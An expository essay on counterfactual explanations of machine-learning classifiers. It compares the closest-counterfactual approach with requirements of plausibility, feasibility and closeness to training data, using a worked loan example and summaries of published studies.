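# Plausibility, feasibility and closeness to the data in counterfactual explanations of classifiers

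## Counterfactual explanations and what the three criteria ask

A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts of a case would have had to differ for a classifier to reach another decision. In the standard example, a bank tells a refused loan applicant that she earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and argued that a bank can offer such explanations, and an applicant can use them, without anyone having to describe the model's inner workings. Their proposal came out of a legal debate over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They thought it gave no binding right of that kind, but that people should receive counterfactuals anyway.

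Almost every decision has many counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which one to show. The obvious choice is the one that changes least. Later authors objected that the smallest change may describe a person who could not exist or call for something the applicant cannot do, so they added three requirements: the counterfactual should be realistic, the person should be able to bring it about, and it should lie near the classifier's training data. These requirements lead to the same choice in easy cases but not in harder ones, and authors use the same few words for all three.

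### The search for a counterfactual

A classifier is a function that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Features such as income and age describe each case, so every case is a point in a feature space with one dimension per feature. A learning algorithm fits the function to training data, which are past cases with known classes. The decision boundary separates points that the classifier puts in different classes, and a counterfactual is an altered version of the original case that lies across that boundary.

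Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers, write the basic problem as follows:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original case, x′ the altered one, f the classifier, y′ the class the person wants, and d a measure of distance. Validity means that the classifier gives x′ the desired class, as the condition requires. Proximity means that d(x, x′) is small. Sparsity means that x′ differs from x in few features, whatever the size of each difference. Proximity and sparsity often go together, but a counterfactual that changes one feature by a very large amount is sparse without being close to x. The closest counterfactual is the solution to the problem as stated, with no added requirements.

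Nothing in the formula rules out an absurd x′. Wachter and colleagues, whose own method balances the distance against the error in the predicted score, already remarked that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one. How helpful it is also depends, they wrote, on whether a feature can change at all and how probable the change is in the real world. Verma and colleagues show how later work put such considerations into the problem. Recast with the desired class as a fixed condition, their extended version reads:

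minimise d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ A

The set A allows only changes to features that the person can alter. The term g grows with the number of features changed, and l grows as x′ moves away from the training data X. Every counterfactual must belong to A, but g and l are only penalties, so a method of this kind can still return a counterfactual far from the data if it is close enough to x to offset the penalty.

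Another formulation searches for an action instead of an altered case. It belongs to work on recourse, meaning a set of actions by which a person can obtain the decision they want. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, state it in this form, where a is an action and x_a is the profile the person has after taking it:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x_a) ≠ f(x), a ∈ F and x_a ∈ P

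F contains the actions that people can realistically carry out, and P contains the profiles that are plausible given the distribution of the data. Unlike the earlier formula, this notation separates feasibility, which is a property of the action, from plausibility, which is a property of the resulting profile. A method can satisfy either condition without satisfying the other.

### A loan application

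A small invented case shows how this happens. A bank scores applicants on three features, with income and savings in thousands of pounds, and approves a loan when

income + 2 × savings + 0.5 × age ≥ 60

An applicant aged 25 has an income of 30 and savings of 4. Her score is 30 + 8 + 12.5 = 50.5, which is 9.5 points too low, so the bank refuses her. The table below shows three of the many ways to make up the difference. The last column adds up the raw changes, which is a crude measure because it treats a year of age as equal to a thousand pounds.

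| Case | Income | Savings | Age | Score | Features changed | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 4 | 25 | 50.5 | – | – |
| Older | 30 | 4 | 44 | 60 | 1 | 19 |
| More savings | 30 | 8.75 | 25 | 60 | 1 | 4.75 |
| Higher income and more savings | 35 | 6.25 | 25 | 60 | 2 | 7.25 |

All three counterfactuals are valid, but which counterfactual is closest depends on the distance measure. By total change, the one with more savings is the closest of all possible counterfactuals, because a unit of savings adds two points to the score, more than a unit of any other feature. By straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual changes all three features a little, to an income of about 31.8, savings of 7.6 and an age of 25.9.

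Suppose that nobody in the training data who earns 30 has savings above 6, while people who earn 35 have savings between 4 and 7. Suppose also that the data contain many 44-year-olds who earn 30 and have saved 4.

The older applicant is then realistic, and the bank has seen many like her. But the 25-year-old can become her only by waiting 19 years, and the explanation holds only if her income and savings stay the same during that time. A rule that age may increase but never decrease would allow this counterfactual. A further rule, such as limiting any increase to a year or two, is needed to exclude it.

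The counterfactual with more savings has the opposite problem. She may well be able to reach it, by selling a car or accepting a gift from a relative, but it has no precedent in the data, where savings stop at 6 for people on her income. It may still be realistic, since thrifty 25-year-olds who earn 30 and have saved 8.75 presumably exist, even if none appears among the bank's past cases. Distance from the training data is evidence that a case is unrealistic, but that evidence is only as good as the coverage of the data. A case can also be unrealistic despite being close to the data. If the bank recorded the number of dependent children, a counterfactual with one and a half children would lie close to thousands of real applicants, though no applicant could have that number.

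The remaining counterfactual, with an income of 35 and savings of 6.25, is realistic and falls within the range the bank has seen. It requires more change than changing savings alone, 7.25 against 4.75. Verma and colleagues draw the same trade-off as two paths across a decision boundary, a short one that leaves the region of real cases and a longer one that stays within it. Whether this applicant can take the longer path depends on facts that are not among the three features. She might be on a fixed pay scale, or be caring for a parent and unable to work more hours, while a colleague with the same figures is due a promotion. Budde and colleagues note more generally that a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another, and that two changes that are possible separately may not be possible together. They also note that savings depend on salary, so a rise in pay would bring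 some of the extra savings. The table treats the two as separate efforts, which may overstate what she would have to do.

The examples that usually introduce the subject do not show how the three criteria differ. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) illustrates an implausible counterfactual with loan applicants who would have to wait until they are 140 years old. Verma and colleagues mention advice to become ten years younger. No one can follow either piece of advice, and a 140-year-old applicant is also unrealistic and far from any data. Because that example fails all three criteria, it does not help readers decide which failure mattered.

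### Different meanings for the same words

The region of feature space where real cases lie is called the data manifold. It is usually much smaller than the set of all possible feature combinations because features vary together. For example, few people have both a very low income and very large savings. Many authors define plausibility in terms of this region. Brughmans and colleagues treat it as a measure of how close a counterfactual is to the data manifold, and add that it can only be measured indirectly, through proxies such as the distance to the nearest training cases. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, which describes an R package, define a plausible counterfactual as "realistic, i.e., close to the data manifold". *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) defines plausibility as likelihood with respect to the training data and calls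 this the commonly considered definition.

Even within this camp, definitions differ in ways that could change whether a counterfactual counts as plausible. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) requires a counterfactual to be probable among cases of the desired class, which is a narrower demand than being probable among cases in general. Suppose most of the 44-year-olds with an income of 30 and savings of 4 had failed to repay and were recorded in the data as bad risks. The older applicant would then be close to the training data as a whole but far from the good borrowers in it. *GradCFA* (2026) measures plausibility by the distance to the nearest training cases, then lets users freeze features or limit their ranges to secure "real-world plausibility". Most other authors would treat those restrictions as a matter of actionability.

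Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "plausible" in yet another sense. They call a counterfactual plausible if it is legitimate, meaning that it does not change attributes such as gender and race. Their definition does not depend on the training data.

The meaning of feasibility varies just as much. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, tie it to density, meaning how thickly the data fill a region. They argue that a counterfactual in a sparse region is of doubtful feasibility in practice, because the data contain no precedents for it. They also want a path of closely spaced real cases to lead from the person to the counterfactual, and their algorithm searches for short paths of that kind. One of their examples shows how easily this notion is confused with a person's ability to make the change. An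 insurer's system advises an unsuccessful applicant with a severe disability to do more sport, and Poyiadzi and colleagues attribute the bad advice to a counterfactual that does not represent the data. But the advice would be no better if the data contained many people who do a lot of sport, because the problem is what this applicant is able to do.

Chou and colleagues hold that a counterfactual has to be plausible before it can be feasible. In their sense of plausible, this means that nobody can reach a state that requires a different gender or race, which is hard to dispute. But Poyiadzi and colleagues, whom they credit with the notion of feasibility, mean density by it, and the claim does not follow from density. A dense chain of real cases can pass from men to women. Poyiadzi and colleagues know this, and their method includes a separate function in which the user forbids such steps.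 The loan example shows a further gap. Applicants of every age from 26 to 44, all with an income of 30 and savings of 4, would form the sort of path that the method looks for, and every step would obey the rule that age only rises.

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the formal versions of these properties vary widely across the literature. Their own definition of plausibility requires the counterfactual to come from the data manifold and "thus be achievable in real life", so it treats achievability as a consequence of being on the manifold. The 44-year-old is on the manifold, which shows that somebody is in that position, but a 25-year-old who needs a loan now learns nothing from it about how to get there.

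Recent work has not settled whether feasibility includes closeness to the data. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, define a feasible counterfactual as one that gets the desired class and respects constraints from domain knowledge and a causal model, for instance that a higher level of education takes time to acquire. They note that such a counterfactual can still be an outlier, and they treat density as a separate requirement. Yet their introduction lists realism as part of feasibility. Verma and colleagues separate the criteria most cleanly, giving actionability and closeness to the data manifold their own entries and their own terms in the formula. Dandl and colleagues also give them separate entries in their list of properties. Separate entries allow a method to satisfy one criterion and fail the other, as the loan example requires.

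From here on each word has the meaning in the second column, unless an author's narrower sense is stated.

| Term | Meaning | Other meanings in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The counterfactual describes a realistic case | Closeness to the data manifold (Brughmans and colleagues; Dandl and colleagues); leaving gender, race and the like unchanged (Chou and colleagues) |
| Feasibility | The person concerned could get from their present state to the counterfactual one | A path through dense data (Poyiadzi and colleagues; Sokol and colleagues); respect for domain and causal constraints (Markou and colleagues) |
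| Actionability | The part of feasibility that fits into rules: only changeable features change, and only in permitted directions and ranges | Close to a synonym for plausibility (Chou and colleagues) |
| Data-manifold closeness | How near the counterfactual lies to the region of real cases, as estimated from the training data | Often goes by the name of plausibility, or of realism (Markou and colleagues) |

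An immutable attribute is a feature that the person cannot change, such as birthplace. Age is a one-way case, since it can only rise.

### What an explanation is for

How much each criterion matters depends on what the person wants the explanation to do. Wachter and colleagues name three purposes: helping someone understand why a decision was made, giving them grounds to contest it, and telling them what could change to bring a different result in future. The refused applicant might want any of these, and the counterfactuals in the example are not equally useful for all three.

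The applicant needs something she can do to get the loan, so a counterfactual that changes her age to 44 is useless to her. For Poyiadzi and colleagues, the purpose of a counterfactual is to get its recipient to try to make the change. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, divide the applicant's problem into two questions: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led her to develop that profile. Knowing the classifier is enough to answer the first, but answering the second also requires knowing how features affect one another in the real world, as income affects savings. Karimi and colleagues found that the great majority of the more than fifty methods they surveyed dealt only with profiles. Budde and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals without a causal model are mainly useful for auditing a decision system and give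 little guidance to the people it refuses. Advice about the future also assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when the applicant comes back.

If she wants to contest the decision, the counterfactual she cannot act on becomes the most useful. It shows that the bank would have lent to an older person with exactly her finances, so she can ask whether the bank is entitled to weigh age in that way. Wachter and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. They trained a small neural network, on data known to produce biased models, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. They then asked what changes would bring each student to an average predicted score. Once they had restricted race to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white. The students could not act on this, but it was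 evidence that the predictions depended on race.

Chou and colleagues would exclude such an explanation. They give "if you were a man, then you would be granted a loan" as an example of what a counterfactual must not say, because it would show an inherent bias in the explanation. But someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about bias in the classifier, and a method that holds gender and race fixed can never reveal it through a counterfactual that changes them. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since any one counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

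A complaint may also concern a mistake. If the bank has recorded savings of 4 for an applicant who has 9, the counterfactual with savings of 8.75 helps her find the error, and she only needs to have the record corrected. Wachter and colleagues defend their neglect of causal links partly on the ground that someone checking a file for errors can reasonably treat the entries as independent, because an error in the savings field does not alter the income field.

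An applicant who only wants to understand the decision can learn from the three counterfactuals together, whether or not she could reach any of them. They show that a thousand pounds of savings counts for as much as two thousand of income or four years of age. The counterfactual with savings of 8.75 on an income of 30 is accurate even though it has no precedents, because the bank's formula would approve it. Poyiadzi and colleagues object that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary, so she may be learning about a judgement that the bank had little basis for making. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual describes only the system's predictions, which need not match reality. In their view it still explains the decision, because the decision came from the system.

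## The view that the smallest change explains best

If a counterfactual describes only the classifier, proximity is a natural way to choose among the many candidates. Wachter and colleagues gave this view its standard form when they wrote that an ideal counterfactual changes the original values as little as possible, and so describes the closest possible world in which the classifier returns the other result.

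### The closest possible world

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis asked when sentences such as "if she had saved more, she would have got the loan" are true. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) explains that we consider the worlds in which she saved more, pick the one most like ours, and check whether she gets the loan there. Lewis also used such sentences to analyse causation. In his analysis, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Freiesleben thinks that counterfactual explanations owe most of their explanatory force to this link with causation.

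Wachter and colleagues borrow Lewis's idea of closeness but apply it in the opposite direction. Lewis starts from a changed fact and asks what would follow, whereas they start from a changed decision and look for the nearest facts that would produce it. Lewis's test does not by itself favour small changes, so preferring them requires a further argument. In the loan example, "If your savings had been £20,000, you would have got the loan" is as true of the applicant as the same sentence with £8,750.

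Freiesleben argues that an explanation that changes more than it needs to can make an irrelevant fact look like a cause. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and shows her a case that differs from the closest counterfactual only in that the applicant is a man. Both cases would get the loan, so gender made no difference, but she will conclude that it did. The argument is sound, but it rules out only idle changes, meaning those she could undo and still get the loan. The counterfactual with an income of 35 and savings of 6.25 is further away than the one that raises savings alone, but neither of its changes is idle, because either change alone leaves her short of 60 points.

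A better argument for strict proximity is that only the closest counterfactual shows the outcome of every nearer case. A rise of 4.75 in savings is the smallest total change that gets the applicant the loan, so she can infer that any smaller change, in any combination of features, would fail. The counterfactual with an income of 35 shows her the outcome only at that point. The closest counterfactual therefore locates the decision boundary, in the sense that it gives a point on the boundary and the distance to it.

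Wachter and colleagues contrast this with a more common kind of explanation, a simple model that approximates the classifier around one case. They drew a curved score function of one variable and fitted straight lines to it over ranges of different widths. Some lines sloped up and others down. They asked what value of the variable would bring the score to −10 or below. The line that fitted most tightly around the original case gave a value at which the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual was a value at which the true score reaches the target.

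The search also needs only a classifier and a distance measure. Wachter and colleagues argue that an organisation would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of even a few medical features, such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and explain it to a lay audience.

They also expect counterfactuals to reveal less about a system than other explanations would, which would protect trade secrets and make the system harder to game. They do not test this, and they assume that the organisation limits how many counterfactuals it gives out. The loan example shows why the limit matters. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she could succeed with savings of 8.75, an income of 39.5 or an age of 44. Each lies exactly on the decision boundary, and three such points determine a linear rule with three features, so anyone who guessed that the rule was linear could work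 out all of it. A counterfactual well inside the approved region would reveal less.

### The loss function

Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, f returns a score instead of a class, and y′ is the score the person wants. In the loan example, f is the bank's points total and y′ is 60. The first term is the squared prediction error, which starts at 9.5² = 90.25 for the applicant and falls to zero when x′ scores exactly 60. It penalises a score above the target as much as one below it, so the search moves towards the boundary and does not go far beyond it.

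The weight λ sets how much the error matters relative to the distance d. If the distance is the plain sum of changes, raising savings adds the most points for a given distance. When λ is below about 0.026, the best solution is to change nothing. At λ = 0.1 savings rise by 3.5 and the score reaches 57.5, and at λ = 1 they rise by 4.625 and the score reaches 59.75. The score approaches 60 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the method solves the problem with increasing values of λ and stops when the result is close enough. A bank with a strict cut-off would still refuse a score of 59.99, so the user has to aim slightly above the cut-off to get a valid counterfactual.

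For a neural network, the loss can have several local minima, points where it is lower than at all nearby points but may not be the lowest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random positions and keep the best result, which may not be the closest counterfactual that exists. They suggest offering the other results as additional counterfactuals.

The distance they recommend is

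d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. Adding up absolute changes gives the L1 distance, which tends to produce sparse counterfactuals. This is why minimizing the total change in the loan example altered only savings, while minimizing the straight-line distance altered all three features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of the distances between each case's value and the feature's median in the data. Wachter and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly affect it.

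### Why scaling matters

Without the division by MAD, the closest counterfactual depends on the units the bank uses for each feature. The table below shows the three ways the applicant could reach 60 points by changing one feature. The last column assumes median absolute deviations of £10,000 for income, £2,000 for savings and 10 years for age.

| Change | Distance with savings in thousands | Distance with savings in hundreds | Distance after dividing by MAD |
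|---|---|---|---|
| Savings + £4,750 | 4.75 | 47.5 | 2.375 |
| Income + £9,500 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Age + 19 years | 19 | 19 | 1.9 |

The closest counterfactual raises savings when savings are measured in thousands of pounds. If they are measured in hundreds instead, the same £4,750 counts as 47.5 rather than 4.75, so the closest counterfactual raises income, although neither the applicant nor the bank's rule has changed.

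Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with their law-school data when they used the squared straight-line distance without scaling. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than entrance-test scores, so a large change in grades added little to the distance. One student's grade average went from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, neither of which is a possible grade. When they switched to the MAD-weighted L1 distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the test scores changed, from 48 to 32.4 for the first student and from 18.3 to 34.9 for the second. The first student's score fell because the target was an average prediction and the original prediction was above average.

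Dividing by MAD makes the units irrelevant, but it also treats a change as small when the feature varies widely from one person to another. That variation is a poor guide to how easily one person can change the feature. Ages vary widely, so in the last column waiting 19 years counts as a smaller change than saving £4,750. The formula also fails if more than half the cases share the same value, because the MAD is then zero. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that users should refine for each subject and task.

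Lewis had a similar difficulty with his possible worlds. Freiesleben reports that Lewis gave some criteria for similarity, such as keeping the laws of nature and matching the actual facts for as long as possible, but admitted that similarity remained the weak spot of his theory. A weighted sum of feature changes does not follow from those criteria, so the idea of a closest world cannot settle whether the applicant should hear about her income or her savings. A small sum also does not guarantee that people will find the two cases close. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that claims about how close a counterfactual must be to be plausible need psychological evidence. In one experiment, people learned more from closest counterfactuals, which is some evidence in favour of proximity.

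### Adversarial examples

The main objection to proximity is that searching for the smallest change also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, for example, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple neural network that read handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy. They then used Wachter and colleagues' method to alter an image of a nine so that the network would read it as a seven. The new image looked almost identical to the original, but the network gave it a very high probability of being a seven. The new image therefore doesn't help a person understand why the network read the original as a nine.

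Wachter and colleagues described the output of DeepFool, a well-known adversarial attack, as "a counterfactual by a different name". They concluded that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original, because these altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images. They thought further research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers. Their case for proximity therefore rests on data with a small number of meaningful features.

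Authors disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples really differ. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. A savings figure means something to an applicant, while the brightness of one pixel does not. Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. For any image of a three there is still some most similar image of a nine, so counterfactuals exist for this classifier, but there are no adversarial examples because nobody can fool it. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's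 purpose.

On these definitions a closest counterfactual can also be an adversarial example, and Freiesleben explains why this happens so often with images. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and those of different digits lie far apart. The nearest input on the other side of the boundary is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's answer there is little better than a guess. Loan data has fewer features, with simpler connections between them, and a sparse change often leaves those connections intact. Freiesleben expects this pattern but does not measure how often it holds. Measuring it would be hard for loans, because nobody knows whether an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 8.75 would have repaid.

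In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out when Wachter and colleagues' method returns nearly the same point as two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) attack. They assumed that the score is linear near the case, f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the feature weights. They also used straight-line distance instead of the weighted L1 distance. The shortest way to raise the score is then to move in the direction of w. All three methods do this and differ only in how far they go.

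The loan example meets both assumptions if distance is measured in a straight line. The weights are 1 for income, 2 for savings and 0.5 for age, and their squares add up to 5.25. DeepFool divides the missing 9.5 points by 5.25 to get about 1.81, then multiplies this by each weight to find the change in each feature. The applicant moves to an income of 31.8, savings of 7.6 and an age of 25.9, which is the closest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues' method approaches the same point as λ grows, and the C&W attack reaches it at one particular setting of its trade-off weight. For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on the gap between the methods, and these limits are lower for cases that start near the boundary.

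They then tested the methods on data about incomes, bail decisions and credit, using logistic regression and neural networks, and found no gap that exceeded the limits. On the income data, the changes from Wachter and colleagues' method had an average rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 with those from the two attacks, where 1 means identical rankings of the features. These experiments also used straight-line distance and let every feature change. With the L1 distance, the counterfactual in the loan example changes savings alone and no longer matches DeepFool's answer.

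The result concerns the search procedures, not the quality of what they find, so it is less damaging to proximity than it may sound. An applicant with an income of 31.8 and savings of 7.6 is not deceptive just because an attack algorithm found her. Searching near the data does not avoid the resemblance to attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that one counterfactual method that stays near the data has the same objective as an attack designed to produce natural-looking adversarial examples, if both use the same model of the data and may change every feature.

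### Unrealistic counterfactuals as evidence about the classifier

A defender of proximity can reply that the strange seven accurately shows how the network behaves. The network classifies an almost unchanged nine as a seven, and anyone checking it before use needs to know that. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that using a second model, trained on the data, to make counterfactuals realistic can hide this kind of defect. The method may return a convincing seven even when the network would also classify a very unconvincing image as a seven. The researchers want counterfactuals that are "only as plausible as the model permits".

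Some evidence suggests that the classifier is at fault. *Counterfactual Training* describes a way to train classifiers with their own counterfactuals, including unfinished ones used as adversarial examples. This training made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and the classifiers harder to attack. If the search method alone were to blame, retraining the classifier should not have helped so much.

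The closest counterfactual is not necessarily the most faithful one, where faithfulness means how well it reflects what the classifier has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues measured faithfulness by generating examples of the desired class from the classifier itself and taking the average distance from the counterfactual to those examples. On Californian housing data, with a group of ordinary neural networks as the classifier, Wachter and colleagues' method had the worst average distance of the seven methods and variants tested, at 4.04, and Altmeyer and colleagues' own method had the best, at 3.69. But this measure favours counterfactuals that are typical of the class as the classifier has learned it, and a case on the boundary is rarely typical. The measure is useful to an auditor who wants to know which features the classifier associates with creditworthy applicants, but an auditor who wants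 to know how small a change can reverse a decision still needs the closest counterfactual.

How much the audit reveals also depends on why adversarial examples exist, which is disputed. Freiesleben describes a theory that they lie in regions where real cases hardly ever occur. If that is right, an unrealistic counterfactual shows how the classifier behaves on inputs it will rarely receive. Another theory is that they arise from patterns that predict the class well but that people do not use. In that case, the counterfactual also shows what the classifier relies on for ordinary inputs, and whether that reliance is a defect is debatable.

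The reply is strongest when somebody could submit the unrealistic input. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays €5 for every item it misdirects and uses a classifier that classifies a zero surrounded by random dots as a five. Anyone can draw dots on an envelope, so the postal service has good reason to look for such cases. He also imagines an applicant who gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. By contrast, the grade average of 8.4 in the law-school data reveals little of practical importance, because no student will ever have that average.

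The reply can also work when the purpose is to contest a decision. An applicant who learns that two more pets would have got her the loan can ask why the bank considers pets at all. But one counterfactual cannot show that a system treats a whole group unfairly, and Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is a better tool for finding systematic bias. When the purpose is to understand a decision, the reply holds only if the person can recognise what changed. She can follow a sentence about pets, but she learns nothing from two images that look the same.

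The reply fails for an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan. Declaring extra pets would be a lie, and acquiring them would help only until the bank corrected its model. If the classifier approves the altered case by mistake, following the advice could leave her with a loan she cannot repay. She needs a counterfactual that the classifier is right to approve, even if it differs more from her current application.

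## The view that a counterfactual should resemble real cases

Some authors look for counterfactuals only where the training data contain similar cases. They accept a larger change from the original in exchange for some evidence that the classifier is right to approve the counterfactual. They disagree about how much evidence is needed. Some are satisfied if a single real case supports the counterfactual, while others want it to lie among many real cases or at the end of a path of real cases that starts from the person's present position.

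### Where the classifier has no examples

A classifier returns a class for every point in the feature space, including points unlike anything in its training data. The class it returns for those points depends on the shape of the function the learning algorithm happened to fit. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two classifiers trained on a two-feature version of the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements. Both classified 78% of the test flowers correctly. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, created a small pocket of one class deep inside another's region. The support vector machine, which fits a smooth boundary, assigned a whole corner of the space to a class with no members nearby. The paper calls such regions artefacts of the classifier.

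Artefacts do little harm to accuracy, because few real cases fall in them. They matter more in a search for counterfactuals, because the search accepts any nearby point of the desired class and may find one in an artefact first. Laugel and colleagues imagine a physician using a diagnostic tool, and argue that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless to her and possibly dangerous.

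Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that if acting on the explanation gives an applicant a profile for which the classifier's predictions are highly uncertain, the applicant may get the loan but runs a high risk of defaulting.

A classifier can still be unreliable where data are plentiful. If many borrowers with similar figures repaid and many others defaulted, the classifier will often be wrong about such borrowers. Methods that stay near the data therefore tend to add a second safeguard, such as a minimum level of confidence or a requirement that the nearby cases belong to the desired class.

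### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel and colleagues want to distinguish counterfactuals that rest on training data from those that rest on artefacts. In their definition, a training case a justifies a counterfactual e if the classifier puts a in its true class and e in the same class, and a continuous path connects the two without meeting the decision boundary. The path is meant to indicate that the classifier groups e and a together for similar reasons. A counterfactual in an isolated region of its class that contains no training case has no such path, so it is unjustified.

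Nobody can check every point on a continuous path when the classifier is a black box, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points. The chain starts at e and ends at a, each step is shorter than a small distance ε, and the classifier assigns the desired class to every point in the chain. The smaller ε is, the closer the chain comes to a continuous path. If ε is too large, a step can jump over a strip of the wrong class and connect two separate regions of the desired class.

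They use these ε-chains to measure how common unjustified counterfactuals are around a case x. The test works as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that belongs to another class and that the classifier puts in that class. Call it a₀, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Scatter a large number of points evenly through the ball and classify them. Set ε to the largest distance between any of these points and its nearest neighbour among them.
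3. Keep the points that get the same class as a₀, and link those that lie within ε of each other. Any point with a chain of links to a₀ is justified.
4. The other points may still connect to a different training case, or to a₀ by a route outside the ball. Extend the search to the next nearest correctly classified case, scatter points in the added shell, and look for new links.
5. Repeat until every remaining group of points has either reached a training case or stopped growing. Groups that never reach one are unjustified.

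The initial ball stops at a₀ because a₀ is a justified counterfactual, so a search for a close one need not go further. In an example with artificial data, a forest of three trees reached 98% accuracy on held-out cases, but the test still found a pocket of unjustified points.

Laugel and colleagues ran the test with forests of 200 trees on four datasets: iris, the artificial "half-moons" data, Boston house prices, and records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They also trained a support vector machine on the house prices, to check that the problem was not limited to forests. In a further experiment, they took only the cases for which at least 25% of the counterfactual points in the ball were unjustified, and checked what three existing methods returned. HCLS searches for the point most likely to belong to the other class within a set distance, Growing Spheres for the closest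 point by straight-line distance, and LORE for a point that changes few features.

| Data and classifier | Cases with any unjustified points nearby | Average share of unjustified points | HCLS: justified | Growing Spheres: justified | LORE: justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| House prices, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
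| House prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The iris average of 0.05% is probably 5%, with the fraction 0.05 misprinted as a percentage. If the average were really 0.05%, none of the few dozen test flowers could have reached the 25% needed for the further experiment.

Unjustified points were common, but the three methods returned them less often than one might expect from the averages. On the reoffending data, even among the cases with the most unjustified points around them, only 2% to 6% of the counterfactuals were unjustified. On iris, the smallest of the real datasets, the figure was 37%. The results support Laugel and colleagues' conclusion that these methods cannot distinguish artefacts from well-founded regions, but the practical effect varies greatly between datasets.

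Of the three methods, Growing Spheres stays closest to the original, and it never did better than either of the others. Laugel and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals further from the original are more likely to fall outside the pockets. Their follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019), reports that less local explanations reduce the risk and that the choice of learning algorithm strongly affects how vulnerable a classifier is.

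Justification is a weaker requirement than it may sound. The bank's rule in the loan example is linear, so the approved points form one unbroken region. A single past applicant whom the bank was right to approve therefore justifies every valid counterfactual, including one with savings of 8.75 on an income of 30 and one with an age of 140. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression, which also has a linear boundary, can never produce an unjustified counterfactual. They also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples count as justified under their definition. If so, justification does not exclude the almost unchanged nine that a network classifies as a seven.

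A single supporting case also gives little protection if that case is an error. Suppose a clerk typed savings of 40 instead of 4 for a borrower who went on to repay. A flexible classifier may approve applicants in a small region around that record, and every counterfactual in the region would then count as justified by the erroneous record.

In a workshop paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), Laugel and colleagues treat closeness to the training data as a separate requirement. They call it proximity, although it concerns the distance to the data and not to the original case. Their measure is

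P(e) = d(e, b) / d(b, c)

Here b is the correctly classified training case of the desired class nearest to the counterfactual e, and c is b's nearest neighbour among such cases. A value around 1 means e is about as close to the data as the data are to one another. For one iris flower, Growing Spheres returned a counterfactual with a value of 0.82, and HCLS returned one with a value of 12.98. Of HCLS's counterfactuals, 86.7% had values below 3, but a few had values of about 14. Moving a counterfactual farther to get it out of a pocket can also move it away from the data.

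### The nearest real case

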